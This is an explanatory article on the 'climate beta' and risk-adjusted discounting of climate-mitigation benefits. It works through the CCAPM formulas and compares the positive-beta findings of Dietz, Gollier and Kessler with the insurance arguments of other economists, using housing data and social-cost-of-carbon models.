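# The climate beta and risk-adjusted discount rates for preventing catastrophes

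## What is the climate beta, and how does it affect the value of mitigation?

The climate beta is the percentage change in the benefit of cutting greenhouse gas emissions that goes with a 1% change in aggregate consumption, the total that people in an economy consume. Economists borrowed the idea from finance, where a share's beta measures how strongly its return rises and falls with the market. They need it because most of the benefits of cutting emissions arrive decades or centuries from now, and a cost-benefit analysis must use a discount rate to convert them into a present value it can compare with the cost of acting today. Over such long periods, small differences in the discount rate have a large effect on the present value. With continuous compounding, a benefit of $1,000 due in 100 years is worth about $135 today at 2% a year and about $18 at 4%.

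Most of the debate over climate discounting has been about the rate for safe benefits, which depends on how much weight future people should get and how much richer than us they are likely to be. But the benefits of mitigation are uncertain, and so is how rich people will be when they arrive. The climate beta measures how the two are related. Standard theory calls for a higher discount rate than for a safe benefit if mitigation's benefits are largest when people are rich, and a lower one if they are largest when people are poor. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, estimate a beta close to one for benefits arriving within about a century, while other economists see mitigation as insurance and give it a negative beta.

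### Two projects with the same expected benefit

Suppose two futures are equally likely. Consumption per person is $80,000 a year in one and $40,000 in the other. Project A pays $100 in the rich future and nothing in the poor one, and Project B does the reverse. Both have an expected benefit of $50.

A risk-averse society should still prefer B, because an extra dollar does more good for people who have less. If a society's relative risk aversion is γ, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about γ%. With γ = 2, a common choice, halving consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much. Measured in dollars of the rich future, project A is then worth $50 and project B is worth $200. A guaranteed $50, whichever future occurs, is worth $125.

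Real public projects differ in the same way. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2026) gives examples of projects that hedge against bad times: earthquake-resistant building standards, capacity to treat pandemic patients and strategic petroleum reserves. New energy and transport capacity mostly pays off in good times, when demand is high.

### The discount rate

The consumption-based capital asset pricing model (CCAPM), which economists developed in the 1970s, turns this preference into a discount rate:

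r = r_f + βπ

Here r_f is the risk-free rate, which applies to a benefit that is certain or unrelated to consumption. The risk premium π is the amount added for a project whose beta is one, and β is the project's own beta. As an illustration, Dietz and colleagues use American financial data from the last 150 years, which give a real risk-free rate of about 1.6% and a premium of about 4.8 percentage points. With those figures, the discount rate is 1.6% for a project with a beta of zero and 11.2% for one with a beta of two.

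To estimate a beta, one takes many possible futures at a single date t, records the benefit B and consumption c in each, and regresses the logarithm of the first on the logarithm of the second. The slope is the beta:

β = cov(ln B, ln c) / var(ln c)

A project can therefore be very risky and still have a beta of zero. If its benefit varies widely for reasons unrelated to consumption, this variation doesn't affect the slope, and a small project of this kind adds nothing to society's overall risk.

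The formula for r follows from a rule about small changes. A project that delivers B at date t raises welfare by B times the value of an extra unit of consumption at that date, written u′(c_t). Dividing by the value of an extra unit today, and discounting for impatience at the rate of pure time preference δ, gives the present value:

PV = E[ e^(−δt) × u′(c_t)/u′(c_0) × B_t ]

Dietz and colleagues then make three standard assumptions. Relative risk aversion is constant, so u′(c) = c^(−γ). Consumption growth is lognormal, so x = ln(c_t/c_0) is normally distributed with mean μt and variance σ²t. The benefit has a constant elasticity β with respect to consumption, so its expected value in a future with consumption c_t is (c_t/c_0)^β. Under these assumptions, the present value becomes e^(−δt) E[e^((β−γ)x)], and the expected benefit before discounting is E[e^(βx)].

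For a normal variable x with this mean and variance, E[e^(kx)] = exp(kμt + ½k²σ²t). The discount rate is whatever r makes the present value equal to e^(−rt) times the expected benefit. Applying the identity once with k = β − γ and once with k = β, taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

r = δ + [βμ + ½β²σ²] − [(β − γ)μ + ½(β − γ)²σ²]

The terms in βμ and β² cancel, which leaves:

r = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ² + βγσ²

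The first three terms are the risk-free rate, r_f = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ². It rises with expected growth, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer descendants, and falls with uncertainty about growth, because that uncertainty is a reason to save. The last term is βπ, with π = γσ².

That expression for π gives a premium far below what markets pay for bearing risk, a gap economists call the equity premium puzzle. With γ = 2 and σ = 4%, it gives 0.32 percentage points. Dietz and colleagues get only 0.2 points from the volatility of consumption in their climate-economy simulations, compared with about 5 points in the stock market. Gollier's later paper uses 2.2 points, an estimate of the premium on a claim to the whole economy's output. Gollier reasons that shares earn roughly three times that premium because their consumption beta is about three. To match the 2.2 points with a γ of only 3, Gollier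 adds rare economic disasters to the model. A beta of one might therefore add between 0.2 and 5 points to the discount rate, depending on which premium one accepts.

### The expected benefit

A higher beta also changes the benefit that the rate applies to. Under the same assumptions the expected benefit at date t is:

E[B_t] = exp(βμt + ½β²σ²t)

The first term in the exponent is trend growth. A benefit that scales with the economy grows as the economy does, and a larger beta makes it grow faster. The second term comes from uncertainty about growth. A benefit with a large beta gains more from unexpectedly high growth than it loses from an equally large shortfall, so this uncertainty raises the average benefit.

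Putting the two effects together, the present value is exp([−r_f + β(μ − γσ²) + ½β²σ²]t). Its exponent increases with β whenever

β > γ − μ/σ²

This is Proposition 1 of Dietz and colleagues. They use mean growth of 2% and volatility of 4%, based on US data from the last century, so μ/σ² is 12.5. The threshold is −10.5 for γ = 2 and −2.5 for γ = 10. Few projects have a beta even as low as −2.5, so they conclude that the present value of most investments, including climate mitigation, rises with beta even though the discount rate also rises. The social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, therefore rises with beta too.

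To see how large the effect is, suppose a benefit due in 100 years would be worth 1 if consumption were still at today's level. The growth figures are the same as before, with γ = 2 and δ = 0.

| Beta | Discount rate | Expected benefit in year 100 | Present value | Present value if the expected benefit is held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.36% | 0.147 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 3.68% | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
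| 1 | 4.00% | 8.00 | 0.147 | 0.018 |

Raising the beta from zero to one multiplies the present value by nearly six. Trend growth multiplies it by 7.4 and the spread of outcomes multiplies it by another 1.08, while the higher discount rate cuts it by 27%. But if the expected benefit is held at 1, as in the last column, the order reverses and the project with the negative beta is worth the most, as with projects A and B.

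Many disputes about the climate beta arise because each side is using a different one of these comparisons, and each is right about its own. People who call mitigation insurance, and conclude that it deserves a higher value, are usually holding the expected benefit fixed and asking how its value depends on whether it comes in good or bad futures. People who say that a high beta raises the social cost of carbon are letting the benefit grow with the economy.

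The constant-elasticity assumption makes it easy to confuse the two. Beta is the slope of a regression line, which also has an intercept. Proposition 1 changes the slope while holding the benefit fixed at today's level of consumption, so in a growing economy a steeper line means a larger benefit in nearly every future. If the benefit is instead fixed at 1 in the median future, where growth follows its trend, the present values for betas of −1, 0 and 1 are about 0.038, 0.025 and 0.020, close to the last column of the table. Almost all of the reversal therefore comes from trend growth rather than risk.

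In practice, how an analyst should use beta depends on the damage estimate available. If a forecast of expected damages in 2125 already reflects a richer world, beta affects only the discount rate, and a higher beta lowers the value of avoiding those damages. If the estimate covers only what the damage would cost an economy of today's size, the analyst has to use beta twice, once to scale the damages with growth and once to set the discount rate. Dietz and colleagues warn against applying the discount rate for a beta of one to benefits that do not scale with growth, because this counts the penalty for risk but omits the accompanying growth in benefits.

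One can also adjust the benefit for risk instead of the discount rate. The certainty equivalent of a risky benefit is the safe amount that society would value equally. In the example with a beta of one, the expected benefit of 8.00 has a certainty equivalent of 5.81, and discounting 5.81 at the risk-free rate of 3.68% gives the same present value of 0.147. Applying the risk-adjusted rate to a certainty equivalent would count the risk twice.

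Proposition 1 is also more fragile than the thresholds of −10.5 and −2.5 suggest, because both correspond to a small risk premium, only 1.6 points even at γ = 10. Getting a 5-point premium from consumption volatility of 4% requires a γ of about 31, which raises the threshold to about +19. At Gollier's 2.2 points, γ is about 14 and the threshold about 1.25, slightly above the beta that Dietz and colleagues estimate for mitigation. Raising γ is a crude way to match market prices, but a model that uses rare disasters instead has the same trade-off, in which a higher beta raises both the growth of the expected benefit and the risk premium. For betas near one, the growth outweighs the premium only while the premium stays below about 2.2 points. Dietz and colleagues lean towards the market premium when they discuss the discount rate, which is hard to reconcile with their reliance on the −2.5 threshold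 when they conclude that present value rises with beta.

### What it costs to ignore beta

Most governments use the same discount rate for all projects, regardless of risk. Gollier attributes this partly to a misreading of a 1970 theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, who argued that a government can spread risk over so many projects and taxpayers that it becomes negligible. Their result holds only if a project's returns are independent of the rest of national income, which means a beta of zero.

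To estimate the welfare loss from using a single discount rate for all projects, Gollier built a model economy in which investors choose among projects with different expected returns and betas. The spread of betas roughly matches that of 49 American industries, which run from 0.02 for healthcare to 2.35 for printing and publishing. Investors who follow the CCAPM discount at 0.86% plus 2.22% times beta. If everyone instead uses the economy's average cost of capital, about 3.1%, they fund too many risky projects and too few safe ones, and the welfare loss is equivalent to a permanent 15% cut in consumption. If everyone uses the risk-free rate, more projects appear worthwhile than the economy can fund, and the loss is 45% when a random 60% of them go ahead. A lone investor who uses the average cost of capital while everyone else follows the CCAPM loses 27%.

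These very large numbers are for an economy in which all investment, private and public, follows the rule, so changing government guidance alone would recover much less. The lone investor's estimated loss also ranges from 9% to 50% when Gollier varies the inputs, although the variants fit the market data less well. The direction of the error seems much more certain than its size. In the survey of professional economists that Gollier cites, more than three quarters supported adjusting discount rates for a project's risk.

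According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires a full adjustment for beta. Its evaluators estimate each project's beta and discount at 1.2% plus 2% times beta, with different parameters for long horizons. The rate is therefore 3.2% for a project with a beta of one and 0.2% for a project with a beta of −0.5. Norway adopted a simplified version in 1997 but dropped it after a 2012 report argued that letting evaluators judge betas encouraged interested parties to pick the assumptions that suited them. This is a serious practical objection, and Gollier reports anecdotes of French lobbies for high-beta sectors trying to bring back a single rate.

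In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a standard discount rate of 3% for the first 30 years, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and 1% for the risk of the average project. They accepted that project-specific betas are better in theory, but found too little good evidence on the betas of British public projects and advised using them only in exceptional cases. They also proposed a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, that pay off most when society is doing badly. The government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five more in part, so the advice on betas and social insurance may not have become Treasury policy.

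## Why did Dietz, Gollier and Kessler find a beta near one?

Economists can't estimate the beta of mitigation from market prices, because avoided climate damage isn't traded. They have to derive it from models of the economy and the climate, and the result depends on what the modeller treats as uncertain. The beta is positive if the main unknown is how fast the economy will grow, and negative if it is how badly the climate will respond to emissions. Dietz and colleagues put both uncertainties into one model and found that growth mattered far more.

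Nordhaus (2011) had already noticed this pattern in *Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon*. He ran RICE-2011, which combines 12 regional economies with a simple climate model, 2,000 times while varying 16 uncertain inputs. The runs with the most warming in 2205 were also the richest on average, because fast productivity growth raised both income and emissions. To illustrate why this matters, Nordhaus imagined that all climate damage came from hurricanes flooding the beach houses of very rich people in very rich futures. Poorer people today would have little reason to pay extra to insure those houses. He called the finding "suggestive rather than definitive" because it depends on how uncertain each input is. The finding also concerns temperature, whereas estimating a beta requires the benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions.

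### The simple model

Let Y be economic output before climate damage, and suppose that cumulative emissions are proportional to Y. Climate scientists have found that, to a good approximation, warming is proportional to cumulative emissions over periods from a decade to centuries. Suppose also that damages D are proportional to warming raised to the power k. If k is above one, each extra degree does more harm than the last. Together, these relationships give D = hY^k, where h combines the damage intensity of warming, the warming per tonne of emissions and the emissions per dollar of output.

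With multiplicative damages, D is a share of output, and consumption is proportional to Y(1 − D). The benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions is the damage that tonne would have done. As a share of output, that damage rises with Y^(k−1), so in dollars it rises with Y^k.

Suppose that only productivity growth is uncertain. A 1% rise in Y then raises the benefit by k%. It raises consumption by slightly less than 1%, because the share lost to damages also grows. Dividing one by the other gives

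β ≈ k(1 − D) / (1 − (k + 1)D)

For small damages this is about k. With k = 2 and damages of 5% of output, it is 2.24.

The sign is positive for two reasons. A richer world emits more, so an extra tonne is added to a hotter planet and does more harm if k is above one. Damages are also a share of output, so they are larger in a richer world. If damages are additive instead, the second effect disappears and Dietz and colleagues' formula becomes (k − 1)(1 − D)/(1 − kD), or about k − 1. With the same numbers, this gives 1.06. The shortcut they suggest, subtracting one from the multiplicative figure, gives 1.24, and it becomes less accurate as damages grow.

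Now suppose that growth is certain, but the warming per tonne or the damage per degree is not. If damages turn out 1% worse than expected, they take 5.05% of output instead of 5%. The benefit of cutting a tonne rises by 1%, while consumption falls by about 0.05%. The beta is therefore

β ≈ −(1 − D)/D

or −19 when damages are 5%, whether they are multiplicative or additive. This is the case for seeing mitigation as insurance, since it pays most in the futures that climate change has made poorer. The number is so large only because consumption barely moves.

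If the two kinds of uncertainty are independent, the regression formula for beta implies that the overall beta is roughly a weighted average of −19 and 2.24. The weights are the shares of the variance in log consumption that each kind causes. Climate uncertainty would have to cause a little over a tenth of that variance for the −19 to cancel out the 2.24.

A rough calculation suggests that climate uncertainty causes much less of the variance in consumption. Suppose damages a century from now are 5% of output, with a standard deviation of half that. A one-standard-deviation change in damages then moves consumption by about 2.6%. In the simulations of Dietz and colleagues, the variance of consumption growth is about 0.1% a year, which accumulates to a standard deviation of about 32% over a century. Climate uncertainty would then account for less than 1% of the variance and would lower the beta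 by only about 0.15. A negative beta would require much larger damages, much more uncertainty about them, or much less uncertainty about ordinary growth.

### The DICE experiment

For a more realistic estimate, Dietz and colleagues modified the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus's single-region model of the world economy and climate. They made ten inputs uncertain and drew 50,000 combinations of their values. For each combination, they cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2015 by a billion tonnes and recorded how much this raised consumption at later dates. They then estimated the beta for each date across all the draws.

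Trend productivity growth is uncertain and initially averages 1.6% a year. Random shocks, which partly persist from one five-year period to the next, also affect productivity growth. Their size and persistence come from American and British data for 1820–2010. Climate sensitivity averages 2.9°C, with a fat upper tail. Two uncertain coefficients set the severity of damages at moderate and high temperatures, and another input sets how damages scale with income. The remaining inputs are population, the rate at which the economy decarbonises without new policy, the cost of clean technology and the uptake of carbon by the oceans and biosphere.

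The betas on the baseline path, where emissions cuts reach only 14% by 2100, were as follows.

| Uncertain inputs | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2165 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Productivity shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Productivity shocks and how damages scale with income | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
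| All ten | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Uncertainty about climate sensitivity lowers the beta most, and its effect grows as warming accumulates. Most of the other inputs make little or no difference when added to the productivity shocks one at a time. On a second path, designed to keep warming to 2°C, there is less warming and so less uncertainty about it, and the beta stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout.

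The beta of 1.05 in the first row is lower than the simple model suggests. With multiplicative damages and k of about 2, productivity shocks should give a beta of about 2. The most likely reason for the gap is that in DICE a richer world's higher emissions barely change the harm from an extra tonne. Warming in DICE rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which offsets the increasing harm from each degree. If damages rise with the square of warming, an extra tonne in the air eventually reduces output by the same percentage whether the concentration is two or four times the pre-industrial level.

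Two other results fit this explanation. On the 2°C path, industrial emissions are zero from 2060, so a richer world no longer emits more, but the beta is still close to one. In RICE-2011, Nordhaus found that the social cost of carbon in 2015 was nearly the same with no emissions controls ($42.68 per tonne of carbon) as with optimal ones ($40.11).

If this is right, nearly all of the beta comes from the assumption that damages are proportional to output, so the value of one is close to being an input. The experiment still shows that climate uncertainty doesn't overturn the result within a century.

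### How well supported are the assumptions?

Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on how damages scale with income is "currently very thin". They rely on a single 2012 study by David Anthoff and Richard Tol, whose estimates come from another integrated assessment model, FUND. Dietz and colleagues argue that damages in this study usually rise with income, often more than proportionally, and that the study does not strongly support a central value other than proportionality. Allowing for uncertainty about the scaling lowers the beta only slightly, as the table shows.

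That test, though, varies how damages scale with income but keeps the average proportional. If damages rose only half as fast as income, the beta would probably be nearer a half. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that development may be poor countries' best defence against climate change, which suggests that damages rise more slowly than income. But some of the damage is deaths, and people will pay more to avoid a risk of death as they get richer.

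The damage function is also partly guesswork, because there are almost no estimates of the damage from more than 3°C of warming. Dietz and colleagues included both a fat-tailed climate sensitivity and steeply rising damages, which other economists had said would make the beta negative, and it stayed positive. This is good evidence against the idea that a small chance of disaster is enough to make the beta negative. It is less convincing if you expect very steep damages, because the steep damage function that Martin Weitzman proposed corresponds to a coefficient three standard deviations above the mean, which only about one draw in 740 exceeds.

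Dietz, Gollier and Kessler also draw the ten inputs independently of one another, without justifying this. An economy that innovates quickly might also decarbonise and adapt quickly, so that rich futures have less climate damage than the model implies. This would lower the beta. *Structural Change and the Climate Risk Premium during the Green Transition* (Zhou and van der Ploeg, 2024) relaxes a related assumption by giving a carbon-intensive sector and a green sector their own productivity shocks. Beta then depends on how easily one sector can substitute for the other. Decarbonisation in this model reduces the volatility of consumption between about 2050 and 2150, and so acts as a kind of insurance, an effect that a model with a single economy-wide shock can't show.

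Newer evidence on damages gives some support to a positive beta. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026) reran several statistical estimates of how temperature affects American GDP, using the same economic and climate projections for each. Among studies that find some persistence in the effect, central estimates of the loss in 2100 range from 0.4% to 3.4% of GDP. If losses are this small, climate probably accounts for little of the uncertainty about American consumption, although poorer and hotter countries could be different. Kopits and colleagues don't re-estimate the beta, but they discount damages separately within each simulated future, so their social cost of carbon automatically reflects any correlation between damages and consumption.

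### How much does a beta near one add to the discount rate?

The discount rate depends much more on the risk premium than on the beta. Dietz and colleagues prefer the stock market's risk premium of 5 percentage points to the 0.2 points from their own simulations, because they think the standard model leaves out sources of risk such as fat tails and uncertainty about how the economy works.

This is the equity premium puzzle again. Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, sees no way to avoid it within the standard CCAPM. If analysts choose time preference and risk aversion to match the return on safe assets, the discount rate for risky projects is arguably too low, but if they match the return on risky assets, the rate for safe projects is arguably too high.

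Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, took the market approach when they updated DICE. A 2023 draft used a beta of 0.6 and a market premium of 6%, which adds 3.6 percentage points to the discount rate. The published version uses a beta of 0.5 and a premium of 5%, which adds 2.5 points to a risk-free rate of 2%. They admit that estimates of the beta have a "thin empirical basis". They also describe it as the riskiness of climate investments such as renewable power, but the return on a solar farm depends on electricity prices and could have a very different beta from the damage the farm prevents.

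Prest instead calculated the premium implied by the GIVE model. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson, Prest and colleagues, 2022) used GIVE to estimate a social cost of carbon of $185 per tonne. GIVE simulates growth and damages together, and its beta averages 0.87. The premium averages 1.3 percentage points and reaches 2.7 by 2300.

| Estimate | Beta | Points added to the discount rate | Resulting cut in the present value of a benefit due in 100 years |
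|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues, market premium | about 1 | about 5 | 99% |
| Dietz and colleagues, premium from their simulations | about 1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023 draft | 0.6 | 3.6 | 97% |
| Barrage and Nordhaus, published version | 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| GIVE, as calculated by Prest | 0.87 | 1.3 on average, 2.7 by 2300 | about two-thirds |

The last column holds the expected benefit fixed. These differences have a large effect on policy. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate a social cost of carbon of $66 per tonne for 2020 under current policies, but $176 with a constant 2% discount rate. The second figure is close to GIVE's, so most of the gap between the two models seems to come from discounting.

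The premium in GIVE rises over time because uncertainty about growth persists. If each year's growth were an independent draw, good and bad years would tend to cancel out. With a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year, average growth over a century would be uncertain by only 0.1 points, and the premium would be the same at every horizon. In GIVE, growth may stay slow or fast for centuries, and average growth to 2100 is uncertain by about a full point. The premium for mitigation is approximately βγσ_t²t, where σ_t is the standard deviation of average growth up to date t. This rises with t unless σ_t shrinks quickly, and is roughly 0.9 points for 2100. GIVE's growth projections are broadly consistent with a statistical study of long-run growth and a survey of experts. Persistence also seems more realistic than being able to predict average growth over the distant future almost exactly.

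### Does growth uncertainty raise or lower the social cost of carbon?

Prest warns against adding a risk premium to the discount rate while calculating expected damages as if growth were certain. Uncertainty about growth also raises expected damages, so including only the premium underestimates the social cost of carbon. Prest finds that draft US government guidance from 2023 discussed the adjustment to the discount rate at length but did not mention the adjustment to expected damages.

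Growth uncertainty has three effects on the present value of damages at date t. It lowers the risk-free rate, adds the risk premium and raises expected damages. Multiplied together, they give

exp(½γ²σ_t²t²) × exp(−βγσ_t²t²) × exp(½β²σ_t²t²) = exp(½(β − γ)²σ_t²t²)

The right-hand side is never below one, so growth uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon in this model unless β = γ. In that case, 1% more consumption raises damages by the same percentage as it lowers the value of a dollar, so growth doesn't change their product.

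Prest's approximate figures for GIVE in 2100 are a beta of 0.86, a γ of 1.245 and a σ_t of 1%. With these, the lower risk-free rate raises the present value by 64%, the risk premium roughly halves it, and the increase in expected damages adds 27%. Together, these effects raise the present value by about 5%. Without the increase in expected damages, it would fall by about 17%.

The result depends on using the same growth uncertainty for all three effects, and a premium taken from the stock market is not based on that uncertainty. Barrage and Nordhaus also assume that average growth is uncertain by 1 point. With their beta of 0.5, the adjustment that Prest calls for would raise expected damages 80 years from now by only about 8%, while a premium of 2.5 points over the same period cuts their present value by 86%. Prest is right that the adjustment is missing, but making it would change Barrage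 and Nordhaus's social cost of carbon much less than replacing the market premium would. Explaining the high market premium by rare economic disasters would not help much either, because if damages are proportional to output, a disaster that makes the world poorer also reduces the damage from climate change.

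## Why do others find a negative beta?

Economists who give mitigation a negative beta see it as insurance. They assume that severe climate damage makes people poor and that cutting a tonne of emissions does the most good when damage is severe. Emissions cuts therefore do the most good in poor futures, so society should discount their benefits at less than the risk-free rate.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion also requires that climate damage be a major reason why some futures are poorer than others. Suppose climate damage will take either 2% or 20% of output, with equal probability, and the benefit of cutting a tonne is proportional to the damage. If output before damage is certain, the beta is about −11. Now suppose that output before damage is also uncertain and has two possible levels, one twice the other, independently of the climate damage percentage. The beta rises to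 almost zero, because doubling output doubles both consumption and the benefit. If the higher level is four times the lower, the beta is about 0.7.

The climate can cancel out the effect of growth while causing only a small share of the variance in log consumption, as in the simple model of Dietz and colleagues. In the twofold case here, that share is 8%. But the example makes a 20% loss as likely as a 2% loss, and a difference of only 0.7 percentage points in annual growth produces a twofold gap in output after a century. In GIVE, economies growing one standard deviation faster and slower than average differ about fivefold by 2100.

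### Who leaves out ordinary growth uncertainty?

In *The Climate Risk Premium*, Lemoine (2015) cites Richard Howarth (2003) and Maria Sandsmark and Haakon Vennemo (2007) for early versions of the insurance argument, which they based on uncertainty about warming or its damages. Zhou and van der Ploeg also cite Sandsmark and Vennemo for the case in which the climate is the main source of uncertainty, and contrast that case with models that include several sources.

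Lemoine cites a 2013 article by Martin Weitzman both for the point that possible catastrophes make emissions cuts more valuable and for the opposing point that uncertainty about ordinary growth makes them less valuable. Weitzman therefore didn't overlook growth. The sign of the beta depends on how much of the benefit of cutting emissions comes from averting a catastrophe that would itself make people poor.

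Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, turned the insurance argument into a computer model called EZ-Climate. In the model, a single decision-maker representing society chooses how far to cut emissions at a series of dates from 2015 onwards, and learns a little more each time about how fragile the climate is. Each period also carries a chance of crossing a tipping point, after which the damage is irreversible. The optimal carbon price starts high and then mostly falls as uncertainty resolves and clean technology gets cheaper. Daniel and colleagues estimate that delaying a carbon price by one year costs society roughly $1 trillion.

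Apart from climate damage, the economy in this model grows at 1.5% a year in every future. The authors acknowledge that the only shocks to consumption come from climate risk, so the third premise is true by construction. They also tried other growth rates, which had little influence on the carbon price, but the decision-maker knew the rate in advance each time, so this didn't test the effect of uncertain growth. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) followed this work with a model that matches the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and found economic support for the Paris Agreement's warming targets.

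### What do house prices show?

Housing is one of the few assets whose price reflects benefits more than a century away. *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) uses housing to look for market evidence on how to discount the benefits of mitigation.

They first estimated the average real return on housing, including rent and after maintenance and property tax. It was between 5.5% and 7.4% a year in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, or about 6%. This is well above the risk-free rate, which makes sense because housing is risky. House prices tend to move with consumption, and they fell by about 30% in real terms during the First World War in the five countries with data.

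For the distant future, Giglio and colleagues relied on earlier work by three of them on British and Singaporean leaseholds, which give a buyer a home for a fixed number of years. A freehold lasts forever, so the price gap between the two is what buyers will pay for the years after the lease ends. In the UK, a lease with 100 to 124 years left sells for 11% less than a freehold on a similar home. If buyers discounted all future rents at 6%, the gap would be less than 1%. The discount rate for rents more than 100 years away has to be about 2.6% to match the data from both countries. The rate for near-term rents must then be above 6% to produce the average return.

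Giglio and colleagues also tested whether house prices reflect climate risk. They measured the share of property listings in Florida, New Jersey, North Carolina and South Carolina that mentioned things like hurricanes and flood zones. They compared homes that a six-foot rise in sea level would flood with other homes in the same postal area. When that share doubled, the homes at risk lost 2% to 3% of their value relative to the others. Their rents didn't fall, which suggests that buyers were worried about future damage and that the homes hadn't already become less pleasant to live in.

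They needed a model to infer the discount rate for mitigation from housing data. In their main version, climate change is a series of rare disasters. Each year there is about a 3% chance of a disaster, which cuts consumption by 21%, after which the economy partly recovers. Faster growth makes a disaster more likely, and so does a previous disaster. Rents fall by more than consumption because land can't move. The recovery explains why buyers discount near-term rents at a higher rate than distant ones, because it means a disaster reduces rents most in the first few years.

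Mitigation in this model pays out in proportion to the damage, like an insurance policy. Its discount rate is below the risk-free rate of about 1% at every horizon, and can be negative for benefits that arrive soon. The rate rises towards the risk-free rate for later benefits, because the economy's recovery shrinks the later damage. Risk-free rates can't be observed in markets for periods beyond a few decades, so Giglio and colleagues use 2.6% as a ceiling. If people discount risky rents at 2.6%, they should discount a safe benefit at a lower rate, and insurance at a rate lower still.

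The housing data don't establish that mitigation is insurance, though. Giglio and colleagues show this by setting up the same model with climate change as a tax on output, which is how they describe Nordhaus's approach. Damages are then largest when the economy is doing well, and the discount rate for mitigation is above the risk-free rate. If the tax rate also rises with output, the discount rate increases with the horizon. The two versions differ because Giglio and colleagues assume that a bad shock raises climate damage in one and lowers it in the other.

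The flood-zone result can't distinguish between them either, because it shows that buyers expect climate change to harm exposed homes, but not whether the harm will be worse in rich futures or poor ones.

The disaster version also leaves out every risk unrelated to the climate. Giglio and colleagues say that adding other shocks wouldn't change its qualitative implications, but shocks to growth would change them if damages rise with output, as their tax version shows. The 3% probability comes from Robert Barro's research on economic disasters in the twentieth century, which were mostly wars and depressions. The model attributes all of that risk to climate change, which makes mitigation look like much better insurance than it would if most future disasters had other causes.

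The 2.6% figure is still useful evidence about the risk-free rate. It is an upper bound on the discount rate for mitigation only if mitigation is safer than housing.

### Can uncertainty raise the social cost of carbon if the beta is positive?

Lemoine asks a broader question than whether the beta is negative: what does uncertainty as a whole do to the social cost of carbon? Let C be future consumption after climate damage, and let ε be the share of it that an extra tonne of emissions destroys. The loss in dollars is Cε, and the value of a dollar is proportional to C^(−γ). Apart from discounting for impatience, the social cost of carbon is therefore proportional to

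E[C^(1−γ) × ε]

Lemoine splits the effect of uncertainty on this expression into three channels. Let v be the variance of consumption divided by the square of its mean. The first two effects are approximate percentage changes from the value without uncertainty.

| Channel | Effect on the social cost of carbon | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary saving | +½γ(γ + 1)v | An uncertain future is a reason to save, and cutting emissions is a form of saving |
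| Damage scaling | −γv | If damages are a share of consumption, they are largest when people are rich |
| Growth insurance | Has the sign of cov(C^(1−γ), ε) | An extra tonne may destroy a larger share of consumption when people are poor |

With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 30% for consumption, precautionary saving adds 27% and damage scaling subtracts 18%. Together they add ½γ(γ − 1)v, which is positive whenever γ is above one. Prest finds that growth uncertainty never lowers the social cost of carbon, even when γ is below one. The results differ because Prest holds the median path of consumption fixed as uncertainty grows, while Lemoine holds the average fixed.

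Only damage scaling and growth insurance affect the beta. Precautionary saving works through the risk-free rate and raises the value of any investment in the future, whether or not it is related to the climate. In *Components of the Social Cost of Carbon Under Uncertainty*, Lemoine (2023) says he can't determine the sign of the beta in general, because damage scaling and growth insurance pull in opposite directions. But he shows that precautionary saving outweighs damage scaling if γ is above one. In his main model growth insurance is also positive, so uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon.

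The published version of *The Climate Risk Premium* (2021) finds that the increase is more than 20% when Lemoine counts damages over 200 years. The largest contributor is uncertainty about how much warming reduces consumption.

The earlier working paper has a different calibration, in which uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon by $78, from $222 to $300 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The separate effects of each source of uncertainty add up to only $34. Much of the remaining $44 comes from futures in which warming and the damage per degree are both high. With all the uncertainties included, damage scaling outweighs growth insurance in this calibration, so the beta is positive. Lemoine's finding that uncertainty makes mitigation more valuable is therefore compatible with the positive beta of Dietz and colleagues and isn't evidence for a negative one.

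### Does an extra tonne do less harm in a richer world?

Lemoine also argues that economists who infer a positive beta from growth uncertainty overlook how carbon dioxide traps heat. It does so at particular wavelengths, and each further tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before. A rich world that has emitted a lot would therefore warm less from one more tonne than a poor world would. This makes growth insurance positive even when growth is the only uncertainty.

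How much this matters depends on how damages rise with warming. The table gives the approximate beta from growth uncertainty alone, assuming that damages are small and multiplicative and that emissions are proportional to output.

| Damage as a share of output | Warming rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration | Warming is proportional to cumulative emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to warming | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |
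| Proportional to warming squared | About 1 | About 2 |

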